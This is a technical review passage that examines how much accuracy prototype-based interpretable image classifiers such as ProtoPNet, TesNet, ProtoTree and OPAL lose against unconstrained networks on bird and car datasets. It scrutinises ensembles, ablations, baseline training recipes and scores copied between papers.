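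A comparison in the ST-ProtoPNet paper suggests that an ensemble's larger number of prototypes explains only part of its accuracy gain over a single network. With 40 prototypes per class instead of ten, a single ProtoPNet on full CUB images reaches 74.2% on VGG-19, 76.6% on DenseNet-121 and 78.5% on DenseNet-161. The ensemble built on the same three backbones scores 80.8% with 6,000 prototypes in total, against 8,000 in each of the enlarged networks. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining backbones whose errors differ.

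Rymarczyk and colleagues list a single TesNet network at 92.6% on Cars with ResNet-34, but the TesNet paper reports 90.9% for that backbone and 92.6% for DenseNet-161. TesNet's gain over ProtoPNet on Cars with ResNet-34 is therefore smaller than their table implies.

### Two classifiers in one model

ST-ProtoPNet is hard to classify as either a single network or an ensemble. It has one backbone with two prototype heads, each with its own small convolutional layers, prototypes and final weights. The model adds the two heads' logits, and the paper lists the result as one model.

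The two heads learn different kinds of prototype. One learns what Wang and colleagues (2023) call "trivial" prototypes, which are produced by the usual training. The separation term pushes trivial prototypes of different classes apart, so they end up far from the boundary between classes. The other head learns "support" prototypes, named after the support vectors of the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that compares inputs with the training examples nearest the boundary. An extra loss term pulls the support prototypes of different classes towards each other. In the paper's examples, support prototypes cover details of the bird, while trivial prototypes sometimes include background, such as the sea behind an albatross.

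For one photograph of a parakeet auklet, the support head gives the correct species 22.925 points and the trivial head gives it 20.313. The model adds the two to get a logit of 43.238.

On cropped CUB images, ST-ProtoPNet beats the ordinary classifier on all six backbones, by 1.3 to 9.6 points. On Cars it ranges from 1.2 points behind to 3.8 points ahead. The authors checked how much of the accuracy comes from merely having two heads by training versions in which both heads learn the same kind of prototype. Averaged over the six backbones on cropped CUB, the results are:

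| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One head, trivial prototypes | 82.7 |
| One head, support prototypes | 83.3 |
| Two heads, both trivial | 83.1 |
| Two heads, both support | 83.6 |
| One head of each kind (ST-ProtoPNet) | 84.2 |

A second head of the same kind adds 0.3 to 0.4 points. Using two different heads adds another 0.6 over the better same-kind pair. This gain is too small to be clear on any one backbone, but it appears on all six. The ordinary classifiers average 79.2%, about 4 points below a model with only support prototypes, so the built-in ensemble accounts for less than a fifth of ST-ProtoPNet's lead.

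Two linear heads on the same averaged feature vector add up to a single linear head with weights w₁ + w₂, so a second head would not let the ordinary classifier represent anything new, and adding one would not be a useful control. Two prototype heads don't combine this way, because each applies max pooling before its final weights. The versions with two heads of the same kind are therefore the better test.

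### Comparing ensembles with single networks

The ProtoPNet, TesNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and ST-ProtoPNet papers compare their ensembles with published scores for individual unconstrained models. None of their main comparisons includes an ensemble of ordinary classifiers on the same backbones, which would show whether the accuracy gap remains when both kinds of model are ensembled.

Comparing an ensemble of three networks with a single network can hide an accuracy gap. On full CUB images, the ProtoPNet ensemble, which includes a DenseNet-161, scores 80.8%. That is a statistical tie with an ordinary DenseNet-161, which scored 80.0% by itself when later retrained for Deformable ProtoPNet. MA-CNN, the best unconstrained model that Chen and colleagues list, was 5.7 points ahead of the ensemble. Their claim of parity on birds holds only for cropped images, where B-CNN scored 85.1%.

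On Cars, Chen and colleagues compare their ProtoPNet ensemble's 91.4% accuracy with the 91.3% to 92.8% of the unconstrained models they cite. But the ordinary ResNet-34 in the TesNet paper scores 92.6% on cropped car images. If the ProtoPNet ensemble used similar images, its three networks combined were 1.2 points less accurate than one ordinary network of modest size. TesNet's ensemble reaches 93.1%, which is 0.3 points above the best ordinary classifier in its paper, a ResNet-152, and 0.7 points below TASN, the strongest unconstrained model the paper lists.

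How much would the ordinary networks gain from the same treatment? Anderson and colleagues provide an estimate for CUB. They averaged the class probabilities of five networks trained by the same method:

| Method | Average single network | Five networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 87.1 | 88.4 | 1.3 |
| DCL | 87.1 | 88.1 | 1.0 |
| MPN-COV | 87.9 | 88.7 | 0.8 |
| S3N | 87.9 | 88.8 | 0.9 |
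| WS-DAN | 89.2 | 90.0 | 0.8 |

ProtoTree is the closest match to this experiment, because its ensembles also average the predictions of networks that share one design and one backbone. Averaging five trees raises accuracy by 5.0 points over a single tree, about five times the gain from averaging five ordinary networks. The gain is larger partly because a single tree makes more errors to begin with, but the ensemble also removes a larger share of them, 28% compared with 7% to 10% for ordinary networks. This suggests that much of a single ProtoTree's error varies randomly between training runs, since averaging removes such errors but would not remove a loss of accuracy that the prototype constraint causes in every run.

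Ensembling both prototype networks and unconstrained classifiers would probably leave a gap, though a smaller one than between single networks. On CUB, one ProtoTree trails the best unconstrained model that Nauta and colleagues list at the same image size by 5.3 points, and an ensemble of five trails it by 0.3. If ensembling five copies of the unconstrained model raised its accuracy by one point, the gap between the two ensembles would be 1.3 points.

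An ensemble of five ST-ProtoPNet networks scores 88.4% on full CUB images, and an ensemble of five copies of WS-DAN, a method from 2019, scores 90.0%. These results come from different papers, and the two groups may differ in training and image size, but the 1.6-point difference is large enough to be clear. A single WS-DAN averages 89.2%, so it at least matches the five prototype networks. WS-DAN is itself a kind of ensemble at test time, since it combines its prediction for the whole photograph with predictions for enlarged crops. Some "single" unconstrained models therefore already have an advantage similar to that of an ensemble.

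Ordinary ensembles might gain far more than one point if their members differed in design, as the backbones of ProtoPNet and TesNet do. Anderson and colleagues report 94.4% on CUB from an ensemble of one WS-DAN and one MPN-COV, and 95.5% from five of each. Both figures exceed HERBS's 93.1%, but they are hard to trust. About 4% of CUB's labels are wrong, so a score of 95.5% would require nearly perfect recognition of the correctly labeled birds, unless the networks had also learned to reproduce the labeling mistakes. Mixed ensembles also tended to score lower on a cleaned version of the dataset than on the original, while single networks and same-method ensembles scored 2 to 3 points higher. Anderson and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest that the label noise somehow makes the networks more complementary.

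### Longer explanations

Combining ProtoPNets raises accuracy but makes the explanation longer. One ProtoPNet for CUB has 2,000 prototypes, and an ensemble of three has 6,000. To check why the ensemble chose one species over another, a reader has to look at 30 comparisons for each species instead of ten.

Chen and colleagues argue that combining networks doesn't change the form of the explanation. They liken a ProtoPNet to a scoring sheet on which each resemblance earns a class some points. Adding the logits of several networks merges their sheets into one, with more rows per class. Wang and colleagues (2021) make the same argument for TesNet and say that it loses no interpretability, and the ST-ProtoPNet paper makes the same claim for its two heads. Rymarczyk and colleagues, however, recommend ensembles for readers who prefer accuracy "at the expense of interpretability", and Nauta and colleagues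 concede that ensembles make the explanation larger.

For weighted sums, the reply is correct as algebra. Each network's logit is a sum of similarities times weights, so the total is too:

combined logit of class c = Σ_m Σ_j w_cj^(m) · s_j^(m)

The superscript m marks the network, and the other symbols are the same as for a single ProtoPNet. Every point in the total still comes from a particular prototype and a particular patch, and the ensemble adds no hidden step.

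The rows are harder to compare than on a single network's sheet, however, because each network measures similarity in its own feature space. A score of 4 in one network need not mean the same degree of resemblance as a 4 in another. A network that produces larger logits also has more influence on the total. In the sparrow example, multiplying network B's logits by six would change its margin from −1.0 to −6.0, and the ensemble would choose the wrong species even though B still ranked the two birds in the same order. The merged sheet can also contain near-duplicates, such as three prototypes of the same bird's head, that disagree about which species the photograph resembles. ST-ProtoPNet's two heads largely avoid lengthening the sheet, since on cropped images the model splits the usual ten prototypes per class into five of each kind.

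The analogy doesn't carry over to trees. An average of five ProtoTrees has five decision paths instead of one, and they may end at different species. A single tree that gave the same answers would need a leaf for every combination of the five trees' leaves. With about 200 leaves per tree, that is 200⁵, or 320 billion, leaves.

The tree ensemble is still much the smaller of the two. If each tree follows only its most probable path, which barely changes the accuracy of a single tree, a prediction from five trees uses at most 45 prototypes. The whole ensemble has 1,008, about half as many as one ProtoPNet. ProtoPool's ensembles are also small, with 606 prototypes for three networks. TesNet's ensemble has about ten times as many. Rymarczyk and colleagues put the ratio at 17 because they count five TesNets, but the TesNet paper describes three.

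## Which parts of the prototype constraint cost accuracy

An ensemble can make up for lost accuracy without showing where a single network lost it, and researchers disagree about whether a single network has to lose any. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models...* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of ProtoPNet, argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Her reasoning is that many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include one that people can understand.

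Elhadri and colleagues are more pessimistic about current designs. They think a prototype network is limited in what it can express because it scores a fixed number of local image features of a fixed size and ignores how they relate to one another. It also can't count how often a prototype occurs.

Both positions can be true. Rudin's argument makes it plausible that some accurate and understandable model exists, but that model may not compare patches with prototypes, and training may not find it. Elhadri and colleagues describe one family of models, and any limit on that family matters only if telling birds or cars apart requires something it can't express. A restricted head can't reach a lower training error than a freer head that includes it as a special case. The restricted head may still have higher test accuracy, because it has fewer ways to fit the quirks of 30 training photographs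 per species.

### What a sum of part scores cannot express

Suppose two species differ only in how their head and wing colors combine. In species X, one is red and the other is black. In species Y, both are red or both are black.

A network that adds up part scores gives each head color and each wing color a fixed number of points. Let h stand for the points that a head color adds to X's lead over Y, and w for the points that a wing color adds. To get all four kinds of bird right, the network needs:

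h_red + w_black > 0

h_black + w_red > 0

h_red + w_red < 0

h_black + w_black < 0

Adding the first two lines shows that the four numbers have a positive sum, but adding the last two shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of points works. More prototypes, negative weights or a different similarity formula won't help as long as each prototype responds to the head alone or the wing alone.

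An ordinary classifier with a linear head on averaged features also adds up one score per patch, so it would fail on these birds too if each patch vector described only its own square of the image.

In practice, both kinds of network can get around this limit because each layer of a deep backbone mixes information from neighboring positions. By the last layer, the vector at the bird's head can also encode the color of its wing. One prototype can then stand for "red head on a black-winged bird" and another for "black head on a red-winged bird", and both can add points to species X. But the explanation shows only a patch of the head, even though the match also depended on the wing.

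A vector's receptive field is the part of the image whose pixels can influence that vector. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues calculated in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that the receptive field averages 100% of the image for most of the backbones used in earlier prototype networks. The smallest average they found was about 70%, for VGG-19.

A receptive field shows only which pixels could matter. Janusz and colleagues list results from a benchmark that tests whether pixels outside the highlighted region do matter, by altering them to disturb the match. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, and TesNet's from 81.6% to 75.8%. The alterations were adversarial, or chosen to do harm, so the drops prove that these pixels have an influence but don't measure how much they matter in an ordinary photograph.

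A decision tree can handle the two species without this blurring by testing whether the head is red and then, on either branch, whether the wing is red. ProtoTree is a tree of this kind, but it has not been more accurate than ProtoPNet. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, report accuracies of 68.7% to 73.2% on CUB for ProtoTree with five backbones pretrained on ImageNet, against 78.0% to 80.2% for ProtoPNet with the same five. ProtoTree also has far fewer prototypes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining parts, but it does suggest that an inability to combine them isn't the main limit on ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds.

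### Projection

Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy before and after projection. They do prove that a test image the network classified correctly by a wide enough margin stays correctly classified, provided projection moves every prototype only a little compared with the prototype's distance from the image.

A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much movement the theorem allows. A prototype of the correct class may move by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from the nearest patch of the image, and that distance may not exceed √(1 − δ). Prototypes of other classes face a similar limit. The proof also assumes that the same patch stays nearest after the move, that every class has the same number m′ of prototypes, and that the last layer gives a class's own prototypes a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Under these conditions the correct class's logit can fall, and any other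 logit can rise, by at most

Δ = m′ · log( (1 + δ)(2 − δ) )

The prediction therefore can't change if the top two logits were at least 2Δ apart.

With ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 for any δ. The guarantee requires a lead of twice Δ, which is about 14 to 16 points, or 1.4 to 1.6 per prototype. A photograph that is easy to classify may have that lead, but a close call between two sparrows probably won't, and fine-grained classifiers make their mistakes on close calls.

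The bound is also loose, since it still allows each logit to shift by 6.9 as δ approaches zero, when the prototypes can hardly move. The theorem doesn't strictly cover ProtoPNet at its first projection, because the network starts with weights of −0.5 between a class and other classes' prototypes, rather than the 0 that the theorem assumes.

The practical evidence that projection lowers accuracy is indirect and doesn't show the size of the loss. According to Carmichael and colleagues, several later networks, including ProtoPFormer, omit projection, usually on the grounds that this improves accuracy. Part of any loss may also be temporary, since ProtoPNet retrains its last layer after projection.

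ProtoQuant rounds the test image's patch vectors, rather than the prototypes, by replacing each with the nearest prototype in a shared set. Janusz and colleagues passed the rounded vectors to the original, unconstrained head of a ConvNeXt-Tiny, which scores 88.4% on CUB with the exact vectors. It scored 84.6% with 500 prototypes, 87.4% with 4,000 and 87.9% with 64,000. With the two larger sets, rounding lowered accuracy by at most one point, even though the head had never trained on rounded vectors.

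### Max pooling and competition

OPAL comes with the most detailed breakdown of a prototype head. Carretero and colleagues built it on a ConvNeXt-Tiny and switched its components on and off. The full head works in four steps:

1. An added layer turns each patch vector into five numbers per class, which makes 1,000 numbers for CUB. Each number is the raw score of one prototype at that position.
2. A softmax rescales the 1,000 scores at each position so that they are positive and add up to 1. One prototype can score high at a position only if the others score low there, so the prototypes compete for patches.
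3. Max pooling keeps each prototype's highest score anywhere in the image.
4. The network scales the resulting list of 1,000 numbers to length 1, which gives a vector z, and compares z with a fixed direction a_c for each class. That direction has equal entries for the class's own five prototypes and zeros elsewhere. The logit is the negative distance −‖z − a_c‖.

Because z and a_c both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2(z · a_c), so the nearest direction is the one with the largest z · a_c. That direction belongs to the class whose five prototype scores have the largest sum. OPAL's rule is therefore simpler than ProtoPNet's, which weights the scores before adding them.

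| Components in the head | CUB | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| Max pooling | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Competition | 57.4 | 48.9 |
| Max pooling and competition | 54.6 | 31.9 |
| Added layer | 82.3 | 86.3 |
| Added layer, max pooling | 77.1 | 73.5 |
| Added layer, competition | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| Added layer, fixed directions | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| Added layer, fixed directions, max pooling | 82.0 | 85.5 |
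| Added layer, fixed directions, competition | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| All four (OPAL) | 85.6 | 90.3 |

*Accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs. Heads without max pooling average over all positions.*

Max pooling alone lowers accuracy by 4.6 points on CUB and 12.1 on Cars, but by only 1.2 to 2.2 points on the other three datasets (Dogs, Flowers and Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has 37 breeds of cats and dogs). The backbone learned its features on ImageNet with average pooling, so some of the loss on CUB and Cars may come from the difficulty of adapting those features in 30 passes over a small dataset, rather than from a limit on what max pooling can express.

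Without the added layer, max pooling and competition together lower accuracy by 29.6 points on CUB and 55.9 on Cars. These are the largest drops in the ablation, but they are weak evidence about competition between prototypes, because without that layer there are no prototype scores to compete and the softmax acts on the backbone's general-purpose features. With the added layer, competition lowers accuracy by 8.6 points on CUB and 15.8 on Cars. Carretero and colleagues did not test the added layer with both max pooling and competition but without fixed directions, so we can't tell from the ablation how much the fixed directions contribute to the complete head.

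The last four rows of the table are more useful, because they all include the added layer and the fixed directions. In these rows, max pooling without competition lowers accuracy by 3.0 points on CUB and 5.1 on Cars, but with competition it raises accuracy by 1.6 points on CUB and makes no difference on Cars.

A separate measurement suggests why. The five prototypes of a bird species have their best matches at an average of only about two different positions in the image without competition, and almost five with it. Max pooling discards most of the grid in either case, but prototypes that match at different positions preserve more of the information.

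OPAL's lead over the ordinary classifier seems to come from training. The head with the added layer and fixed directions, but without max pooling or competition, scores 85.0% and 90.6%, even though it averages over the whole image and points to no particular patch. As Carretero and colleagues describe it, the added layer is linear, so an ordinary linear head could rank the classes in exactly the same way. The two heads differ only in how they are trained. With the published formula, even a perfect match gives the right bird species a probability of only about 2%, so the training loss never gets close to zero and keeps pushing the features towards their class directions.

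Changing the training in this way raises accuracy by 0.8 points on CUB and 2.8 on Cars over the ordinary classifier, whose accuracy is low compared with what other teams get from the same backbone. Adding max pooling and competition, which turn the head into a prototype head, then raises accuracy by 0.6 points on CUB and lowers it by 0.3 on Cars. Both differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Explanations on CUB also improve, with the share of prototypes that keep to one body part rising from 40.3% to 50.5%.

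Tying the decision to single patches doesn't measurably reduce OPAL's accuracy, but it doesn't explain its lead over the baseline either. OPAL also skips projection, and its backbone can use information from well beyond the patches it highlights, so the result doesn't extend to networks that must use real training patches or patch features that contain only local information.

### Fewer prototypes

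A short explanation needs few prototypes per class. Janusz and colleagues tested how this limit affects accuracy by pruning a trained ProtoQuant, keeping only the prototypes with the largest weights for each class. They then trained some of the pruned networks further. Carretero and colleagues instead trained OPAL with one, three, five and ten prototypes per class from the start. OPAL is a useful comparison because it uses the same type of backbone.

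| Prototypes per class | ProtoQuant, pruned | ProtoQuant, pruned and fine-tuned | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.8 | – | – |
| 50 | 85.1 | – | – |
| 30 | 82.8 | – | – |
| 20 | 77.5 | – | – |
| 10 | 67.2 | 86.1 | 84.5 |
| 8 | 62.7 | 84.8 | – |
| 5 | 56.1 | 78.2 | 85.6 |
| 3 | – | – | 85.2 |
| 1 | 31.3 | 42.0 | 81.3 |

*Accuracy on CUB in percent, with ConvNeXt-Tiny.*

Pruning ProtoQuant to ten prototypes per class lowers its accuracy from 87.76% to 67.21%, and fine-tuning brings it back to 86.07%. Most of the 20.6-point drop therefore came from pruning a classification head that had learned to spread its evidence over many prototypes. The loss that remains after fine-tuning is 1.7 points with ten prototypes per class, 3.0 with eight and 9.5 with five.

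OPAL doesn't follow this pattern. It is most accurate with five prototypes per class, but with one it still classifies 81.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 42.0% for ProtoQuant. A small part of that difference arises because ProtoQuant's classes share prototypes, and at one per class only 182 remain for 200 species. When two species depend on the same single prototype, the one with the larger weight always scores higher, so at least 18 species can never be the top prediction.

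The main reason is probably that OPAL trains its backbone together with the prototypes, while ProtoQuant learns its prototypes on a frozen backbone. A trainable backbone can combine several clues about a species into one vector, so a single prototype can detect them all. This is the same workaround as in the example of the red and black birds, and it has the same drawback. A single prototype that identifies four out of five birds can hardly represent just a beak or a wing. Even so, one prototype per class isn't quite enough for the harder datasets. With one per class, OPAL is 2.9 points below its baseline on both CUB and Cars, although it is above the baseline on Dogs and Oxford-IIIT Pet.

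The total number of prototypes matters less than the number each class may use. With no limit per class, ProtoQuant scores 86.0% with a shared set of 500, 86.9% with 1,000 and 87.7% with 4,000, and larger sets add almost nothing. At 500, its head is 1.4 points more accurate than the original head on the same rounded vectors. Janusz and colleagues trained ProtoQuant's head on the rounded vectors and the original head on exact ones, which is enough to explain the difference, though they take it as a sign that a small set filters out noise.

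ProtoPShare lost accuracy after merging prototypes and readjusting only the last layer, but ProtoPNets trained from the start with equally few prototypes were even less accurate.

### Smaller receptive fields

Prototype networks may get around the limits of adding up part scores because each of the backbone's patch vectors depends on a large part of the image. If so, making that part smaller should lower their accuracy. Carmichael and colleagues' PixPNet allows a rough test because it takes its patch vectors from an earlier layer of the backbone, where each vector depends on a smaller part of the image. It keeps projection but drops the last layer's weights, so a class's logit is the unweighted sum of its ten similarities.

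For three VGG backbones, Carmichael and colleagues tried two cutting points on uncropped CUB images:

| Backbone | Receptive field, earlier cut | Accuracy | Receptive field, later cut | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3 | 33.5% | 78.1 | 2.8 |
| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4 | 52.5% | 79.8 | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.1 | 70.4% | 80.1 | 3.0 |

*Receptive fields as an average share of the image, accuracies in percent.*

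The earlier cut shrinks the receptive field by a factor of about three and lowers accuracy by about three points. On Cars, the same change to VGG-16 lowers accuracy by 4.9 points, from 84.9% to 80.1%. The most accurate PixPNet on CUB, at 81.8%, uses a ResNeXt backbone in which each vector's receptive field covers the whole image.

These differences are an upper limit on the accuracy lost to locality itself, because the earlier cut also removes several layers of processing. The layers matter a lot even when receptive fields are nearly equal. VGG-16 cut where its receptive field covers 15.7% of the image scores 76.4%, while ResNet-18 cut at 15.4% scores only 57.2%. Separating the two effects would require a backbone that keeps its depth but has a small receptive field, which Carmichael and colleagues did not test.

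In their abstract, Carmichael and colleagues claim better interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy", which is fair as a comparison with older prototype networks. PixPNet on VGG-19 is 7.4 points more accurate on full images than the original ProtoPNet with the same backbone. Even the VGG-13 version, whose vectors each depend on a tenth of the image, comes within half a point of the best single ProtoPNet on full images. But they trained no ordinary classifiers, so their results don't show the gap between PixPNet and an ordinary classifier with the same backbone. They also acknowledge that they gave up network depth in PixPNet for interpretability.

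### Do better explanations go with higher accuracy?

Huang and colleagues found that the prototype networks with the best explanations were also the most accurate, which suggests that the constraint is not the main cause of lost accuracy. They measured explanations in two ways, using the 15 body parts that annotators have marked on every CUB photograph.

The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that match the same body part in at least 80% of the test images of their class. A part counts as matched if it falls inside a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the prototype's best match in the image. The stability score measures how often the box still contains the same parts after random noise is added to the images.

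| Model, with ResNet-34 | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 70.1 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 15.1 | 53.8 |
| ProtoPool | 80.3 | 32.4 | 57.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 81.1 | 39.9 | 57.0 |
| TesNet | 82.8 | 53.3 | 65.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 84.0 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Ordinary classifier | 82.3 | – | – |

*All figures for CUB, in percent.*

Consistency and accuracy both rise from each row to the next, and the order is nearly the same for the other four backbones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two improve together and that this reconciles interpretability with accuracy.

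The correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't show that one causes the other, because the networks in the table differ in many ways at once and better training may raise both scores. When accuracy changes for some other reason, the two often don't rise together. Among the five ProtoPNets, the one on VGG-19 has the highest consistency, 31.6%, but is tied for the lowest accuracy. ProtoTree gains 9 points of accuracy over its best ImageNet version when it uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, and 5 more in an ensemble of five, but its consistency falls from 21.5% to about 17%.

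Results from other groups are also mixed. PixPNet's VGG-13 version, which has the small receptive field, is more consistent than its VGG-19 version, which has the large one (66.9% against 47.6%), but it is less stable (45.0% against 64.2%) and less accurate (75.3% against 80.1%). Carretero and colleagues list LucidPPN, a 2025 network that uses a separate model to find body parts, with a consistency of 71.2% against OPAL's 50.5%, but LucidPPN is 4.1 points less accurate.

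Huang and colleagues also found that, within individual ProtoPNets, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes had higher accuracy, and that consistency increased during training. Both findings could arise without consistency improving accuracy. A bird with a striking head is easier to recognize and also easier to match at the same spot every time, and a network early in training has both low accuracy and low consistency.

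Huang and colleagues' changes to the network itself are better evidence, because each alters one thing at a time. In ProtoPNet's last layer, prototypes of other classes can lower a class's logit, and training sometimes gives a class's own prototype a negative weight. Huang and colleagues restricted this layer so that each class uses only its own prototypes, with positive weights that add up to 1. This tighter constraint raised accuracy on all five backbones, by an average of 1.2 points, and raised average consistency from 51.5% to 62.5%. They also added a loss term that keeps the deep features spatially aligned with those of earlier layers, which raised accuracy by another 0.6 points and consistency by another 3.4.

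Those experiments show that a stricter rule can improve both a prototype network's accuracy and its explanations. They can't show whether prototypes reduce accuracy compared with an unconstrained head, which has no prototypes and so no consistency score for the table.

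## How baselines, pretraining and tuning change the measured gap

The measured accuracy loss from using prototypes depends on how well the unconstrained classifier used for comparison was trained. In 2026, two teams got very different accuracies from the same ordinary networks. Carretero and colleagues trained theirs as baselines for OPAL, and Janusz and colleagues list theirs as baselines for ProtoQuant.

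| Ordinary classifier | CUB, OPAL paper | CUB, ProtoQuant paper | Cars, OPAL paper | Cars, ProtoQuant paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 84.5 | 71.9 | 89.0 |

*Accuracies in percent.*

The two papers differ by 4.2 to 17.1 points, which is more than most of the gaps that researchers are trying to measure. PIP-Net's 84.3% on CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny is 0.1 points above one baseline and 4.1 points below the other. The same thing happens to other prototype networks with this backbone:

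| Prototype network | CUB | Gap to 84.2 | Gap to 88.4 | Cars | Gap to 87.8 | Gap to 92.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | +0.1 | −4.1 | 88.2 | +0.4 | −4.2 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | −2.7 | −6.9 | 91.6 | +3.8 | −0.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | +1.4 | −2.8 | 90.3 | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| ProtoQuant | 87.6 | +3.4 | −0.8 | 92.6 | +4.8 | +0.2 |

Seven of the eight gaps are positive against the lower baselines, and only one is positive against the higher ones.

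### Two training recipes

Carretero and colleagues train for 30 passes over the data with the Adam optimizer, a fixed learning rate and batches of 64 images. They set aside 20% of the training images to decide which version of the network to keep, which leaves about 24 photographs per bird species for training.

Janusz and colleagues also train for 30 passes per stage, but with batches of 1,024 images and a learning rate that rises for five passes and then gradually falls. They add several techniques to discourage the network from memorizing the training set. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain. These techniques are especially useful when each class has only 30 photographs. The paper gives this recipe for ProtoQuant but doesn't describe the baselines' training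 separately, so readers can't tell which component accounts for the difference in accuracy.

Cropping doesn't explain the difference on birds. Carretero and colleagues crop the CUB images, which makes the task easier, but their baselines are still lower. They don't crop the Cars images, so cropping could explain some of the difference there if Janusz and colleagues did crop those. The higher baselines may also be slightly inflated, because Janusz and colleagues appear to choose and score their networks on the same images, but that is unlikely to account for 12 or 17 points.

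An older result also suggests that the OPAL baselines are low. In 2018, Chen and colleagues got 81.5% accuracy from an ordinary ResNet-152 on cropped bird images. Carretero and colleagues got 76.0% from the same architecture, also on cropped images, and 80.7% after adding OPAL. Their prototype network is 4.7 points above their own baseline but 0.8 points below Chen and colleagues' baseline from eight years earlier.

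### OPAL's 45 comparisons

Carretero and colleagues compared OPAL with ordinary classifiers on nine backbones and five datasets. They report that OPAL beat the baseline in 37 of 45 cases and tied it in two. The average gain was 2.9 points, and the largest loss was 1.0.

Most of the gain comes from two datasets. OPAL leads by an average of 4.5 points on CUB and 7.6 on Cars, but by only 0.9 on the other three (dogs, pets and flowers). Birds and cars are also where the baselines look weakest. In the ConvNeXt family, the ordinary classifier gets worse as the backbone gets bigger:

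| Backbone | CUB, ordinary | CUB, OPAL | Cars, ordinary | Cars, OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 81.7 | 85.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 82.1 | 86.3 | 82.1 | 91.4 |

*Accuracies in percent.*

A larger backbone can usually do at least as well as a smaller one from the same family, so the falling scores suggest that the recipe suits the larger ordinary networks badly on these two datasets. OPAL's lead on Cars grows by 6.8 points, from 2.5 with ConvNeXt-Tiny to 9.3 with ConvNeXt-Base. Only 1.1 of those points come from OPAL's improvement, and the other 5.7 come from the baseline's decline.

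The 45 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they all use the same training settings. If those settings favor OPAL's head over a linear one, they could do so on every backbone.

Two heads trained in the same way have had equal effort in one sense, but the recipe may bring one of them closer to its best accuracy than the other. Call the distance from that best accuracy the shortfall. Then

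measured gap = real gap + (shortfall of the ordinary classifier − shortfall of the prototype network)

On CUB with ConvNeXt-Tiny, the measured gap is 1.4 points in OPAL's favor. If the 88.4% that Janusz and colleagues report is attainable under the same conditions, the ordinary classifier scored at least 4.2 points below what it could reach, and OPAL would have to gain at least 2.8 points from better training to tie. With ResNet-50, it would have to gain 3.7 points on CUB and 4.7 on Cars. It might do so, but Carretero and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout, so their experiments can't show whether it would.

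With this short training recipe, OPAL's lead over the ordinary classifier on birds and cars is larger than chance would explain on all nine backbones. Its accuracy on CUB also varies less across the backbones, by 6.2 points compared with 11.6 for the ordinary classifier. Someone who can't do much tuning may well get a more accurate network with OPAL, but this doesn't establish whether prototypes reduce the highest accuracy a backbone can reach.

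### Numbers copied from other papers

Retraining every earlier network takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy published scores into their own tables. Those tables then omit the conditions that produced the scores.

Carretero and colleagues compare eight earlier prototype networks with an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny and describe the comparison as aligned by backbone. That is true of the newest ones, such as PIP-Net and LucidPPN. The CUB scores for the five oldest match published results from other backbones:

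- ProtoPNet's 79.2% comes from ResNet-34.
- ProtoPShare's 74.7% matches its results with ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.
- TesNet's 84.6% comes from DenseNet-161.
- ProtoTree's 82.2% and ProtoPool's 85.5% come from a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist weights.

The gaps change with the choice of baseline. ProtoPNet is 5.0 points below its baseline in the table, but 3.1 points below Chen and colleagues' own ordinary ResNet-34, which scored 82.3%. TesNet leads by 0.4 points in the table, but by 2.4 points over Chen and colleagues' DenseNet-161. ProtoTree has a further disadvantage because it scored 82.2% on full test photographs, while the ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline classified cropped ones.

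A copied score can also come from the wrong kind of model. Janusz and colleagues list ProtoPool with ResNet-50 at 85.5% on CUB and 91.6% on Cars. The CUB figure is for a single network, but the Cars figure matches ProtoPool's ensemble of five. A single ProtoPool with ResNet-50 scored 88.9% on Cars, which is the figure Carretero and colleagues use. At 91.6%, ProtoPool appears to beat the ordinary ResNet-50 by 2.6 points and ProtoQuant by 3.4, but at 88.9% it is 0.1 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.7 above ProtoQuant, and both differences could be chance. The error was presumably an accident, since it makes Janusz and colleagues' own model, ProtoQuant, look worse.

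The 85.5% in the same row is also misleading, because this ProtoPool started from a backbone pretrained to recognize wildlife, while Janusz and colleagues start their own backbones from ImageNet weights.

### Pretraining on wildlife photographs

iNaturalist contains many photographs of birds, so a backbone pretrained on it has a head start on CUB. ProtoTree, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and ST-ProtoPNet all owe their best single-network scores on CUB to a ResNet-50 with iNaturalist weights.

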